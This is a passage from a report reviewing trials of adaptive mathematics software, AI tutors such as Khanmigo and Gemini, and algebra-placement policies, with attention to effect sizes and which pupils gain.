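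Lost teaching time could also have held exam results back. Teachers in the program schools had fewer ordinary lessons to cover the textbook, and they told the researchers that they went faster and spent less time on revision. But the Delhi trial suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. There the program was added to normal schooling, so pupils lost no lessons, yet the average effect on school mathematics exams was still zero. Pupils in the top third, whose software exercises were closest to grade level, did improve on school exams. The Delhi pupils also made small gains on exams in Hindi, a subject in which they were less far behind.

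Muralidharan and Singh read the Rajasthan result as fairly good news because pupils lost up to half of their ordinary lessons in a subject without doing clearly worse in its exam. The result is less good for a pupil whose next step depends on that exam. The researchers left grades 9 and 10 out of the trial because board exams in those years have serious consequences. Nearly all the teachers found Mindspark useful, but mainly for understanding and not for exam performance.

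### A program tied to the year's curriculum

A trial in the Dominican Republic shows that adaptive software can help with grade-level material too. In *Improving Student Outcomes through Adaptive Learning Platforms*, Lopez and Pineda (2026) studied 1,333 ninth graders in 38 classrooms. In 19 randomly chosen classrooms, pupils spent two of their seven weekly mathematics hours on ALEKS, a program that estimates which topics a pupil has mastered and which they are ready to learn. The other 19 kept their usual lessons.

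The full ALEKS course for ninth grade covers more than 600 topics, so two local experts cut it to 337, keeping the year's curriculum and essential earlier material. The median pupil had mastered nine of these at the start, then spent about 14 hours on the program over the school year and learned 45 more.

After six months, pupils in the classrooms with only the software scored 0.28 to 0.31 SD higher than those with ordinary lessons, and did better on both below-grade and grade-level questions. About two months in, when pupils had mostly been practising earlier material, nearly all of the gain was on below-grade questions. The grade-level gain appeared only by the end, and it was not significant without adjustment for pupils' starting characteristics. Still, the order makes sense if pupils first filled gaps and then moved on to the year's work. They did not improve in data and probability,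 which the software didn't cover, so they had not simply become better at taking tests.

Pupils at all starting levels seemed to benefit, although the estimates for any one level are imprecise. The software had no detectable effect on dropout or absence. Lopez and Pineda found that pupils in the software-only classrooms were more likely to choose easier tasks in an exercise measuring persistence. They tested many secondary outcomes and call these results exploratory, so this one may be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is a drawback that mathematics scores don't measure.

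In nine of the 19 software classrooms, about a fifth of the pupils were also offered small-group tutoring. These nine classrooms scored only 0.09 SD above the comparison classrooms, a difference that was not significant. Their pupils used ALEKS less, including those who had no tutor. Lopez and Pineda suggest that having human help available reduced pupils' own efforts with the software.

Chance is a simpler explanation, since only nine or ten classrooms received each version of the program. If the tutoring made no real difference, the best estimate of the software's effect comes from combining both groups, and is about 0.19 SD. That is close to the result in Rajasthan and well below the headline figure of about 0.3 SD.

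### A government program in Andhra Pradesh

The state government of Andhra Pradesh began using adaptive mathematics software in 520 schools in 2019, for pupils in grades 6 to 9. Each school got 30 tablets. Before each chapter of the state curriculum, the program tests pupils for gaps and gives them videos and questions on what they missed. The economist Michael Kremer, who co-wrote the Kenyan tracking study, leads a team evaluating the program.

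The research team's registry entry describes a comparison of 60 schools with the program and 60 without it. The team independently tested pupils on material from second grade up to their own grade. According to the UChicago Center in Delhi's *UChicago Study by Michael Kremer Highlights New Insights for EdTech Research* (2025), pupils with the program gained nearly two extra years of learning over about 17 months.

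That result is hard to compare with the other trials because the size of a "year of learning" depends on how much pupils normally learn. Two extra years would be 0.2 SD in a school system where pupils usually gain 0.1 SD a year, and 0.6 SD in one where they gain 0.3. The announcement gives no figure in SD. ConveGenius, the company whose product the researchers tested, co-organized the event where Kremer presented the result.

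According to the registry entry, the team drew the 60 program schools from the 500 or more that already had the software, and each school's chance of selection depended on how much it had used it. Unless the analysis corrects for this, the average may not represent a typical program school. Pupils also took the tests on tablets, which those in the program schools used every week but others may not have. The researchers are now comparing tablet and paper tests to find out whether familiarity inflated the gains, and have returned to 40 program schools and 40 comparison schools to see whether the gains last.

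As planned, the trial could miss moderate effects. The smallest effect it could reliably detect is about 0.25 SD (Cupito, 2025, *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India*), slightly larger than the effect Mindspark had in Rajasthan.

### Why the effects differ

| Trial | What it compared | Average effect (SD) | Effect on weak pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Barros and Ganimian, India | Level-matched and grade-level exercises in the same software, for 9 months | 0.05, not significant | 0.22 in the bottom quarter |
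| Van Klaveren and colleagues, Netherlands | Adaptive and static practice software | None detected | No gain reported; strong pupils did 0.08 better with static practice |
| Muralidharan and colleagues, Delhi | A voucher for after-school software and small-group teaching, or no voucher, for 4.5 months | 0.36 in mathematics, 0.22 in Hindi | Similar to strong pupils' |
| Muralidharan and Singh, Rajasthan | Software in school hours and ordinary lessons, for 18 months | 0.22 in mathematics, 0.20 in Hindi | Similar in SD, larger relative to normal progress |
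| Lopez and Pineda, Dominican Republic | Software for two of seven weekly hours and ordinary lessons, for 6 months | 0.28 to 0.31; 0.09 with tutoring, not significant | Similar to strong pupils', but imprecise |
| AEA RCT Registry, Andhra Pradesh | Schools with and without the government program, for about 17 months | Announced only as nearly two extra years of learning | Not announced |

The whole products had larger effects than adaptivity alone, as one would expect, since all pupils in the first two experiments had software to practise with. But the products also succeeded in places where most pupils were far behind the curriculum. Eighth graders in Rajasthan, for instance, were on average about four grades behind in mathematics. In the Kenyan model of tracking, pupils learn nothing from a lesson too far above their level, so replacing it with a matched one can only help. The same reasoning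 fits the experiment by de Barros and Ganimian, where only the pupils with the lowest starting scores clearly benefited from matching.

The quality of the teaching that software replaces or supplements also matters. In the Delhi trial, pupils in the bottom third who lost the lottery made no measurable progress in mathematics in four and a half months, so almost any instruction they could follow would have been an improvement. De Barros and Ganimian point to an earlier program that produced moderate to large gains in government schools in the Indian state of Gujarat. Linden found in a 2008 paper that the same software had no benefit in a well-run network of charity schools in that state, and Muralidharan and Singh note that it lowered scores when it replaced the teachers' lessons.

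Distance from the curriculum can't explain all of the gains, though. If it did, the weakest pupils in Rajasthan's government schools should have gained more in standard deviations than the strongest, and in mathematics they didn't. Even the strong pupils may often have been behind grade level and so needed material matched to their level too. Or much of the gain may have come from parts of the package that help everyone, such as regular practice and immediate feedback. The experiment by de Barros and Ganimian is weak evidence for the second explanation. Matching alone had no measurable effect on three quarters of the pupils, but those pupils attended selective schools and barely used the software.

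For a school considering an adaptive program, the trials suggest first checking how many of its pupils can't follow their current lessons. If most can, as is probably true in the Dutch schools, adapting the level may add little to ordinary practice software. The benefit is harder to predict for a pupil who is three years behind in a school with good teachers, because such a pupil has much to gain from easier material but may already be getting some of it from the teacher.

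## Whether practice below grade level keeps learners from later courses

A pupil three years behind learns little from grade-level lessons, so it makes sense to give that pupil earlier material. But later courses and exams come at fixed ages. Mindspark's users in Rajasthan learned more mathematics without doing better on their school exams. A pupil who spends years on earlier material may also never study the topics that the next course requires, especially if the pupil catches up slowly.

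### How long catching up takes

Suppose a girl enters sixth grade ready for third-grade mathematics. The curriculum moves up one grade level a year, so she gains on it only by the amount that she exceeds that pace:

years to catch up = grade levels behind ÷ (grade levels covered per year − 1)

| Grade levels covered per year | Years to catch up | Distance behind at the start of ninth grade |
|---|---|---|
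| 1 | Never | 3 grade levels |
| 1.25 | 12 | 2.25 grade levels |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 grade levels |
| 2 | 3 | None |

A student who has covered two grade levels in five years of school has averaged 0.4 a year. Even if she roughly tripled her pace, to 1.25 grade levels a year, she would leave school before she caught up. If a program raised her pace by half, which is roughly what Mindspark did for average mathematics gains in Rajasthan, she would cover 0.6 grade levels a year and fall further behind.

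The formula assumes that she has to learn everything she missed. To start algebra on time in ninth grade, she would need to cover six grade levels in three years. But if algebra depends on only half of that material, she needs to cover only three, which would take 2.4 years at 1.25 grade levels a year. So a program that skips the right topics may get her to algebra on time even if speeding her up would not be enough. But someone has to decide what to skip, and a topic that algebra doesn't need, such as probability, may still appear on an exam.

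### What a program can do about the gaps

Under a strict mastery rule, a program keeps the girl on each skill until its estimate of her knowledge passes a threshold. She would practise third-grade multiplication in September whatever her class was studying. If she advanced 1.25 grade levels a year, then even with the program following its rule correctly, she would start ninth grade still working on sixth-grade material.

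A program can instead start with grade-level work and go back to earlier material only when necessary. When the class begins ratios, the program gives her a ratio problem. If she fails because she can't find equivalent fractions, it teaches those and then returns to ratios. She meets every topic on time, but a few minutes of help may not make up for three years of missed material.

A school can also guarantee a learner time on both earlier and current-grade material, for instance by reserving two lessons a week for each. Unless the school adds lessons, though, each gets half the time it would get alone.

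### Algebra for everyone

American schools have tested the effects of earlier access on a large scale with Algebra I. Pupils normally take one course a year in a five-course sequence that starts with Algebra I and ends with calculus. A pupil who starts in eighth grade can finish by twelfth grade, but one who starts in ninth grade has to take two courses in one year to do so.

From the 1990s, many districts put more pupils into algebra early so that schools could not sort them out of it. In California, the share of eighth graders taking the course rose from 16% in 1999 to 65% in 2013. According to *Ahead of the Game?* (Huffaker, Novicoff and Dee, 2024), well-prepared pupils generally gained from early algebra, while studies consistently found that low scorers gained nothing or did worse. Domina and co-authors attributed a modest fall in California's tenth-grade mathematics scores to the policy.

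San Francisco had one of these policies, and many of its pupils had to repeat the course. Across two school years before 2014, only 19% of the city's tenth graders, and 1% of its Black tenth graders, had passed the state mathematics test without repeating any mathematics.

The Kenyan model of tracking would predict this for pupils whose lessons are far above their level. But most of these policies changed the course and did little to help weaker pupils follow it.

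### Algebra with trained teachers

In 2019, the Sequoia Union High School District, near San Francisco, put some of its lowest-scoring ninth graders straight into Algebra I, in classes with pupils at or near grade level. These students would normally have taken Algebra Readiness, a slower course that did not count toward entry to California's public universities. The district gave teachers of the Algebra I classes coaching, about 15 days of training, five extra planning periods a week and more freedom to adjust the pace.

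Dee and Huffaker (2026), in *Accelerating Opportunity*, followed 1,039 ninth graders whom the schools had randomly assigned to the new classes or to their usual course. Only 165 were below grade level, and of these, 67 went into the new classes and 98 into Algebra Readiness.

In eleventh grade, the below-grade pupils from the new classes scored 0.19 SD higher on the state mathematics test, or 0.20 SD after adjustment for pupils' characteristics. After Dee and Huffaker corrected for testing three groups of pupils, the adjusted result fell just short of statistical significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.059).

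The table shows how far the below-grade pupils got. The figures for the new classes are approximate because they combine the rate in Algebra Readiness with an estimated effect.

| Outcome | Algebra Readiness | Supported Algebra I |
|---|---|---|
| Passed Algebra I by the end of tenth grade | 64% | 72% |
| Passed geometry by the end of tenth grade | 1% | 23% |
| Passed Algebra II by the end of eleventh grade | 1% | 16% |
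| Passed Algebra II by the end of twelfth grade | 9% | 21% |
| Met the public universities' mathematics requirement | 14% | 15% |
| Graduated from high school on time | 81% | 84% |

The differences in geometry and in Algebra II by eleventh grade are clearly significant. The difference in Algebra II by twelfth grade is significant only at the looser 10% level, and the remaining differences are not significant. So the new classes got more pupils into later mathematics courses, but there is no sign that they qualified more pupils for university.

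Many pupils found Algebra I hard, and about half had to repeat it or take a bridge course in tenth grade. The other half went on to geometry, compared with only one pupil from Algebra Readiness, the remedial course. Pupils who struggled in algebra therefore ended up about where the remedial course would have put them. Below-grade pupils in the new classes don't seem to have been discouraged from school either. They missed fewer days and were 13 percentage points more likely to stay in the district through twelfth grade.

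The trial can't separate the effects of the harder course, the stronger classmates and the teachers' training. Most of the eight teachers had volunteered, so they may have been unusually good. Dee and Huffaker reply that pupils who started at grade level made no significant gains with the same teachers, and that the effect was no smaller at a campus without volunteers. Both points weaken that explanation, although a good teacher could matter more to weak pupils than to strong ones.

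A middle group, nearly at grade level, did less well at first. They were 13 percentage points less likely than similar pupils to pass geometry by the end of tenth grade, though they had caught up a year later. These pupils normally took Algebra I with a second period of support, which they lost in the new classes. The extra time may have helped them more than the better-trained teacher did.

### Twice the time

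Chicago's main form of support was extra time. The city had ended pre-algebra in ninth grade, and in 2003 it began giving a second daily period of algebra to ninth graders who had scored below the national median. In *Intensive Math Instruction and Educational Attainment*, Cortes, Goodman and Nomi compared pupils just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were nearly identical except for the extra period.

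The double dose raised pupils' test scores and the number of credits they earned. It also raised high school graduation and college enrollment rates by more than the test score gains would have predicted.

The benefits may have been narrower than this suggests. In a working paper, *A Double Dose of Algebra*, the same economists wrote that the policy was "not particularly effective for the average affected student". It worked best for pupils with relatively good mathematics and weak reading, perhaps because the lessons had pupils explain their reasoning in words. The comparison also applies to pupils near the national median, who were not three years behind. The policy changed who pupils' classmates were and how they were taught, so the extra time was probably not the only cause.

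### What older detracking studies add

Detracking means putting pupils from different tracks into one class. *Four decades of research on the effects of detracking reform* (2009) pooled studies from 1972 to 2006 and found that low achievers did 0.28 SD better in detracked classes. That estimate is based on eight groups of pupils in six studies and uses a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary from study to study. The estimate falls to 0.11 SD under a fixed-effects model, which assumes one true effect and so gives large studies more weight.

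The gap between the two figures suggests that the smaller studies found larger effects. That can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so I trust a figure near 0.11 more than the headline one. That lower figure is also within the range that the 2026 English study found for low attainers in mixed classes. Only four of the review's 15 studies were experiments.

The review reports no effect for average or high achievers, but its interval for them runs from −0.05 to 0.39 SD, so the data could also fit a large benefit.

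### San Francisco delays algebra, then brings it back

San Francisco took the opposite approach to the universal algebra policies when it stopped offering Algebra I before ninth grade in 2014. Every eighth grader, including strong pupils, then took the standard grade-level course, Math 8. The district wanted pupils to learn the basics more thoroughly and hoped that sorting them into different courses later would narrow racial gaps.

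Huffaker and colleagues compared successive year groups and found that participation in Advanced Placement mathematics initially fell by 15%, or six percentage points. Most of the decline was in calculus and among Asian and Pacific Islander pupils. The decline shrank as more pupils accelerated in other ways, such as by taking a course that combined Algebra II with precalculus. Large racial gaps in advanced courses remained.

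Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, describes this as the opposite of what the district intended. That is a slight overstatement, since the gaps persisted and other changes over those years could have affected the comparison. But some strong pupils did lose access to calculus because of the policy, and there is no clear evidence that weaker pupils got further.

After parents sued and voters backed the return of algebra, the district began a pilot in 2024. Three schools put all eighth graders into Algebra I instead of Math 8. Six others offered algebra as an elective in addition to Math 8, which doubled mathematics time for pupils who took both.

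In the education news article *A New Approach to Algebra in 8th Grade Seems to Produce Big Benefits*, Schwartz (2026) reports that pupils who took both algebra and Math 8 gained almost an extra year of learning on the eighth-grade state test, compared with similar pupils who took only Math 8. Those who took only algebra did no better than similar pupils in Math 8. The news site K-12 Dive reported substantial gains for both groups of algebra pupils, but the district's summary agrees with Schwartz.

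Pupils who took algebra alone skipped the eighth-grade course, yet did about as well on the eighth-grade test as pupils who had taken it, and they had studied algebra too. But Mission Local reports that more than 19% of them repeated algebra in ninth grade, compared with 9% of those who took both courses. That comparison is biased in favor of taking both, because those pupils had chosen algebra as an elective, while the other schools enrolled everyone in algebra.

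Less prepared pupils also seem to have benefited from taking both courses. The San Francisco school district's *Parent/Guardian Survey on 8th Grade Math Options* (2026) reports meaningful gains for pupils who chose the elective without meeting its minimum criteria, but it gives no figures, and these pupils may have been unusually motivated. Schwartz reports that gains were larger among pupils who had met the state's standards in sixth grade, so offering both courses could raise everyone's scores and still widen the gap.

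In March 2026, the school board voted 4–3 to offer algebra to all eighth graders from the 2026–27 school year. According to SFUSD's *Shaping Math Learning Together* (2026), 19 schools enroll pupils who meet the academic criteria in both Math 8 and algebra by default, which gives them 440 minutes of mathematics a week, twice the standard amount. Other pupils can choose algebra as an elective. Well-qualified pupils can skip Math 8 if their families consent, though Dee advises against it. Two more schools are trying a faster course that fits algebra into the three years of middle school.

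In the San Francisco pilot schools that offered eighth-grade algebra as an elective, only 13% of pupils from underrepresented minorities met the criteria for automatic enrollment. Dee told Napolitano (2026), in *San Francisco Brings Back 8th-Grade Algebra to Broader Student Group*, that wider access will increase achievement gaps unless the district also prepares more pupils in earlier grades. That means finding and filling gaps in pupils' knowledge years before eighth grade, while they still have time to catch up.

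### Software that starts at grade level

Zearn, a mathematics program from an American non-profit of the same name, applies the grade-level approach to software. Each lesson ends with a quiz, and pupils must get every question right before they move on. They get help with their mistakes and can try as often as they like. But Zearn advises teachers to move the whole class to each new unit together, including pupils who haven't finished the last one, so a pupil can be stuck for only a few weeks.

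*Efficacy of Zearn Math over two years in grades 3 to 5*, by Pane, Doss and colleagues, reports a trial by the research organization RAND in 64 schools in a Texas city. The researchers picked half of the schools at random to use Zearn. They followed more than 10,000 pupils for two years, 60% of whom had started below grade-level proficiency.

| Pupils | State test of grade-level material (SD) | Adaptive test covering many grade levels (SD) |
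|---|---|---|
| All | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Below proficiency at the start | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Neither result on the state test, the trial's main measure, was statistically significant. The researchers had designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.17 SD, so it could easily miss one of 0.07 SD. The results on the adaptive test were each significant, but would not have been if Pane and colleagues had counted them among the main tests and corrected for the number of comparisons.

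Schools in the comparison group used other programs, and the adaptive ones mostly had pupils fill gaps first. The trial therefore roughly compares filling gaps first with starting from grade-level work, though the Zearn schools also spent more time on software and got more coaching in the second year. Its results show no sign that starting from grade-level work harmed weaker pupils.

Zearn's estimated effect was smaller on the state test, but it should have been larger there if the program's main advantage were access to grade-level material. Its help with mistakes may have filled earlier gaps, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Pupils with low starting scores also completed fewer grade-level lessons than others, even though they had access to them and used the program for about as long.

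Other studies of Zearn don't settle the matter. Hashim (2024) estimated a gain of 0.03 SD in Louisiana schools that used it regularly. A small trial in six Colorado schools estimated a gain of 0.16 SD, which was not statistically significant. Zearn's own studies found advantages of 0.27 to 0.40 SD for pupils who met its usage goals, but pupils who meet those goals are probably more motivated than those who don't.

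### The case for filling gaps first

People who favor filling gaps first argue that later math builds on earlier math. Algebra uses fractions constantly, so a pupil who can't handle fractions has to learn both at once and may learn neither. They can point to the low scorers who gained nothing from universal algebra, and to the half of Sequoia's below-grade pupils who couldn't go straight on to geometry.

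Filling gaps first also has the better record in software. Pane and colleagues acknowledge that the good reputation of adaptive programs comes from products that take this approach, and that most programs still do. In the Dominican trial of ALEKS, learners gained on earlier material first, which also fits the argument for filling gaps first.

These are good reasons to teach the missing material, but not to delay the current course until a pupil has mastered all of it. Pupils who took Algebra Readiness, a class meant to prepare them for algebra, learned less and took longer to reach later courses than similar pupils who started algebra at once with support. But it was an ordinary class with one pace for everyone, and a good adaptive program might have prepared them faster. Nobody seems to have compared such a program with starting the course at once with support and then followed the pupils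 through high school.

The best choice probably depends on how much time is left. A fourth grader who is one year behind and covers 1.5 grade levels a year will catch up in two years, well before algebra, so a mastery rule does little harm. An eighth grader who is three years behind can't catch up that way before ninth grade. That pupil needs the algebra course, extra time, and help with the earlier skills each unit requires. A program with data on a pupil's pace and the date of the next course could calculate whether the pupil will catch up in time, and warn the teacher while the plan can still be changed.

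## Who uses adaptive software and AI tutors, and who gains

Any forecast of when a pupil will catch up depends on how many hours the pupil spends on the program. In ordinary schools, pupils spend few hours on it, and stronger pupils tend to learn more from each hour. Staff who supervise practice can get all pupils to spend more time on the program, but helping weaker pupils learn as much per hour as stronger ones has proved harder.

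### How a helpful program can widen a gap

A pupil's total gain from a program is:

total gain = hours used × gain per hour

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong pupil practises for 20 hours a year and gains 0.006 SD an hour. A weak pupil practises for 10 hours and gains 0.004 SD an hour. Both gain, but the gap between them grows by 0.08 SD.

| Pupil | Hours | Gain per hour (SD) | Total gain (SD) |
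|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| Weak | 10 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Weak, with the same hours as the strong pupil | 20 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| Weak, with enough hours to gain as much | 30 | 0.004 | 0.12 |

A school that timetables 20 hours for both pupils cuts the growth in the gap to 0.04 SD. To stop the gap growing at all, it would have to give the weak pupil 30 hours, help that pupil learn more per hour, or offer the program only to weak pupils.

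### What ordinary use achieves

Developers often report gains only for pupils who used their program as recommended. In a 2022 study by Khan Academy, a non-profit that provides online mathematics exercises and videos, pupils who met the recommended minimum of 30 minutes a week gained 0.26 standard deviations, but only 4.7% of pupils met it. In *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024), the education adviser Laurence Holt found similarly low use of other programs. He argues that the remaining 95% gain little or nothing, and that the heavy users might have done as well with pencil and paper.

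The evidence is mixed on whether heavy users are mostly advantaged pupils. Holt cites a study of Zearn in Washington, DC, in which heavy users were more likely to be white or Asian and to come from high-income areas. The Khan Academy study found no particular pattern.

Taryn Eames and colleagues, in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world* (2026), estimated the effect of ordinary use from three years of data on more than 200,000 American pupils. A class that practised on Khan Academy for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD compared with no practice. The gains rose roughly in proportion to practice time, to a projected 0.085 SD at 30 minutes a week. Light users therefore seem to benefit, but only a little. This surprised Emma Brunskill, one of the researchers, who had expected practice to help only above some minimum amount (Stanford University, *Even small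 amounts of online math practice can improve skills*, 2026).

The 0.26 SD result in the earlier Khan Academy study is three times the projection for 30 minutes of practice a week. Some heavy users will have practised for longer than that, but much of the difference probably reflects the kind of pupil who practises that much.

Eames and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by ignoring each pupil's own hours. Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* that they instead used the average hours of the pupil's classmates, and compared years in which the same teacher's classes practised more with years in which they practised less. They also checked whether reading scores rose in the years with more mathematics practice, which could happen if the teaching had improved generally, and found no link. A change that affected only mathematics, such as a better textbook,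 could still bias the result. Yamkovenko and another of the researchers work for Khan Academy, and Brunskill serves on its research advisory board.

Higher-achieving pupils gained most, partly because they practised for longer and completed more skills. The gains of strong and weak pupils were more equal when the researchers measured them per skill mastered instead of per hour. This suggests weaker pupils learn a fair amount from each skill they master but master fewer.

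Brunskill therefore advises teachers to watch pupils' progress through the program rather than the time they spend on it. That could help a teacher notice a pupil who is clicking through exercises without learning. But if a strong pupil masters four skills an hour and a weak pupil two, the weak pupil still needs twice as long to master the same number.

### An AI tutor in Tennessee

In 2023 Khan Academy added Khanmigo, an AI chat tutor that gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy and Khanmigo together for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The trial covered only pupils below grade level, who already had a daily remedial mathematics session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with exercises matched to each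 pupil's test results. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching and software.

The program raised scores by an average of 0.06 SD a year, which was significant only at the 10% level. The effect was 0.02 SD in the first year, when pupils practised less, and 0.08 SD in the second, and only the second-year effect was significant. Because stronger pupils didn't take part, this small gain should slightly narrow the gap between them and weaker pupils. Among participants, the effect did not differ significantly by starting score, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate differences.

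Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, argues in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the figure to remember is 0.14 SD. He points out that 14 of the 18 schools used other software in their comparison classes, so the comparison was tougher than one with no technology would have been. That is a fair point about all the estimates. But he is wrong to describe the 0.14 as the result for pupils who stayed in the remedial sessions for the whole second year. Oreopoulos and Low calculated it by scaling up the effect on everyone assigned to the program, because those pupils spent on average only 61% of that year in the sessions. The calculation assumes that the program did nothing for pupils after they left, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some of the benefit.

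Pupils hardly used the AI tutor. In the second year, 96% of them sent it at least one message, but the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days. Even in sessions where they made a mistake, the median pupil messaged it 17% of the time. Most of the messages they did send contained little mathematical thinking:

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answers to the tutor's questions, with no explanation | 39.4% |
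| Clicks on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, such as a request for an essay on pizza | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret, as Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge. When a tutor asks what six times eight is, many pupils will reply just "48", including those who are following closely.

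The trial can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the exercises. Oreopoulos and Low compared the gain per hour of practice, about 0.007 SD, with estimates for Khan Academy without AI, which were about 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in classes that mastered skills efficiently. The similarity fits their view that practice produced the gains. But the 95% confidence interval around their estimate runs from about zero to 0.015 SD, so the comparison couldn't detect even a fairly large contribution from the tutor. The low use of the tutor is better evidence for their view, since a tutor can't do much for pupils who rarely write to it.

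### Guided chat in Sierra Leone

Pupils in Sierra Leone used an AI assistant much more, because their teachers built lessons around it. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 grade 7 and 8 mathematics classes. Half of the classes spent two of their four weekly lessons on Guided Learning, a mode of the Gemini assistant that mostly responds with questions and hints. The teacher introduced the topic and supplied opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

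Google had asked for 12 hours over eight weeks, and 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached that. Conversations in which pupils mainly wanted an answer accounted for only 5% of messages. On a test written by an outside organization, the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than the other classes (95% CI 0.027 to 0.488).

Pupils who started with stronger mathematics gained more. For each SD of starting skill, the effect rose by 0.195 SD (interval 0.074 to 0.315). The estimate for an average pupil in this analysis was 0.250 SD, so for a pupil one SD below average it was:

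0.250 − 0.195 = 0.055 SD

That is too small to distinguish from zero. A pupil one SD above average would gain 0.445 SD, about eight times as much. The estimated benefit would disappear at about 1.3 SD below average, if the effect changes at a steady rate down to that point.

Classmates had the same timetable, so unequal hours are unlikely to explain much of this difference. Stronger pupils seem to have learned more from each hour of guided chat. Google suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading are the main barriers for weaker pupils. Reading may matter less than expected, since the effect did not vary noticeably with pupils' initial reading scores, although most of the pupils read poorly.

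The results also differed by grade. Eighth graders with Gemini scored about 0.35 SD higher than those without it, while seventh graders scored 0.08 SD lower. Only 16 of the classes were in grade 7, so that small loss may be due to chance. Both grades took the same test, and the eighth graders had presumably started with higher scores. Stronger pupils may therefore have appeared to gain more partly because more of them were eighth graders, who had already studied many of the topics in grade 7.

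The Gemini trial tested guided chat in class, not placement by level. Everyone in a class worked on the teacher's topic, and the two pupils in a pair read the same replies. If one couldn't follow, the stronger partner could carry on the conversation alone, although the pupils swapped roles each lesson and the teacher walked around to help. A weak pupil could be as lost as in an ordinary grade-level lesson. Mindspark, which did place pupils by level, produced similar gains for strong and weak pupils in Rajasthan. The Gemini result is a reason for caution about AI lessons pitched at the whole class, but it is weak evidence about software that first assesses what each pupil can do.

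### Supervised practice in Uttar Pradesh

The northern Indian state of Uttar Pradesh gave its government boarding schools access to Khan Academy in 2022, along with teacher training, a helpline and awards for the best schools. In 2023–24, only 44% of the 27,309 registered pupils logged in at all. Internet connections and electricity sometimes failed, teachers took a long time to set up accounts, and few schools set aside lessons for the program.

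Oreopoulos and colleagues then randomly assigned some of these schools a full-time supervisor whose only job was to make the program work. The supervisors ran two sessions a week for each class, dealt with technical problems and stopped pupils from playing games. They also chose exercises, and for about six weeks had pupils fill gaps from earlier years. Pupils who practised every week could earn certificates, medals and earphones.

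Over 31 weeks, pupils with a supervisor used Khan Academy for 47.4 minutes a week, compared with 7.2 minutes in the other schools, which had the same program and timetable. The supervised pupils scored 0.44 SD higher in mathematics. The gain was 0.52 SD for the third of pupils with the highest starting scores, 0.41 SD for the middle third and 0.38 SD for the lowest third, though these differences could be due to chance. Taking the figures at face value, the weakest third gained nearly three quarters as much as the strongest, a far more even result than in Sierra Leone.

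The average of 0.44 SD is probably somewhat too high. It leaves out six schools where the researchers suspected cheating on the first test, including four of the five schools that had given up on the program. With those six schools included, the effect is 0.33 SD, which is a better guide to what a government could expect if it hired supervisors everywhere. More than 40% of pupils in both groups missed the final test, and one of the researchers works for Khan Academy.

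Even the lower figure is much larger than American results for similar amounts of practice. The supervised pupils did about 19 more hours of mathematics than the others. At the American rate of about 0.005 SD an hour, that would have raised their scores by only 0.09 SD. The supervisors may have made each hour more productive, and pupils with a supervisor mastered about one more skill per hour. The gain also depends on what the hours replaced, as in the Mindspark trials, where ordinary lessons taught many pupils very little.

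### Human tutors for the weaker half

Schools can also direct human help to the pupils who benefit least from software. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied 635 pupils in grades 5 to 8 at an American school that used IXL, an adaptive practice program. In the autumn, pupils worked with the program alone. In the spring, university students joined them by video call twice a week.

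Tutors approached pupils who had scored below the median on the previous year's state test and gave each about seven and a half minutes a session. Pupils above the median had to ask for help and got one to three minutes.

Among pupils near the median, practice time rose by 25% from autumn to spring and the number of skills they mastered rose by 36%. Their growth on a standardized test went from about 1.2 times the national norm to 2.2 times for pupils whose tutors approached them, and from 1.5 times to 1.7 for those who had to ask. The difference between the two improvements narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065), but it was significant when the researchers included pupils further from the median.

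Inside the software, however, the gap widened. Across all pupils, the stronger half had mastered about three more skills than the weaker half in the autumn, and five or six more in the spring. Human help may have improved weaker pupils' understanding in ways that a count of skills misses. It's also possible that the test exaggerated their progress. The winter test marked the end of the autumn period and the start of the spring one, so if weaker pupils happened to do badly that day, their autumn growth would look too low and their spring growth too high. The study had no comparison group without tutors to reveal such an error.

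An earlier study by the same group compared pupils who had both human tutors and software with similar pupils who had only software. Tutors made no significant difference to state test scores on average, but pupils one SD below the mean gained an extra 0.15 SD. Neither study was a randomized trial, but together they make it plausible that weaker pupils benefit more from a person's attention. That would also help explain why gains were fairly even under supervision in Uttar Pradesh.

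Combining tutors with software can save money while keeping most of the learning gains. Gurung and colleagues cite a year-long randomized trial in which each tutor worked with two pupils while two others used software, and the pairs swapped on alternate days. Pupils gained 0.23 SD, close to the 0.26 SD from full-time tutoring in another trial, and the program cost 30% less.

### Choice, design or timetable

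Pupils may barely use a program because they choose not to, because of how developers designed it, or because of how schools scheduled it. The evidence supports different explanations for why pupils do little practice and why they seldom ask an AI tutor for help.

Low practice time is mainly a scheduling problem. Yamkovenko notes that pupils in American classrooms usually don't decide how long they spend on Khan Academy. Holt cites a Harvard study of DreamBox, a similar program, in which differences in use came more from teachers and schools than from pupils' preferences. In Uttar Pradesh, use rose more than sixfold after supervisors arrived, although the program didn't change. Khan Academy reports that pupils in school districts are about 14 times as likely to reach the recommended amount of practice as people who use the site independently. That comparison overstates the effect of schools,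 because some independent users presumably want help with only a single problem.

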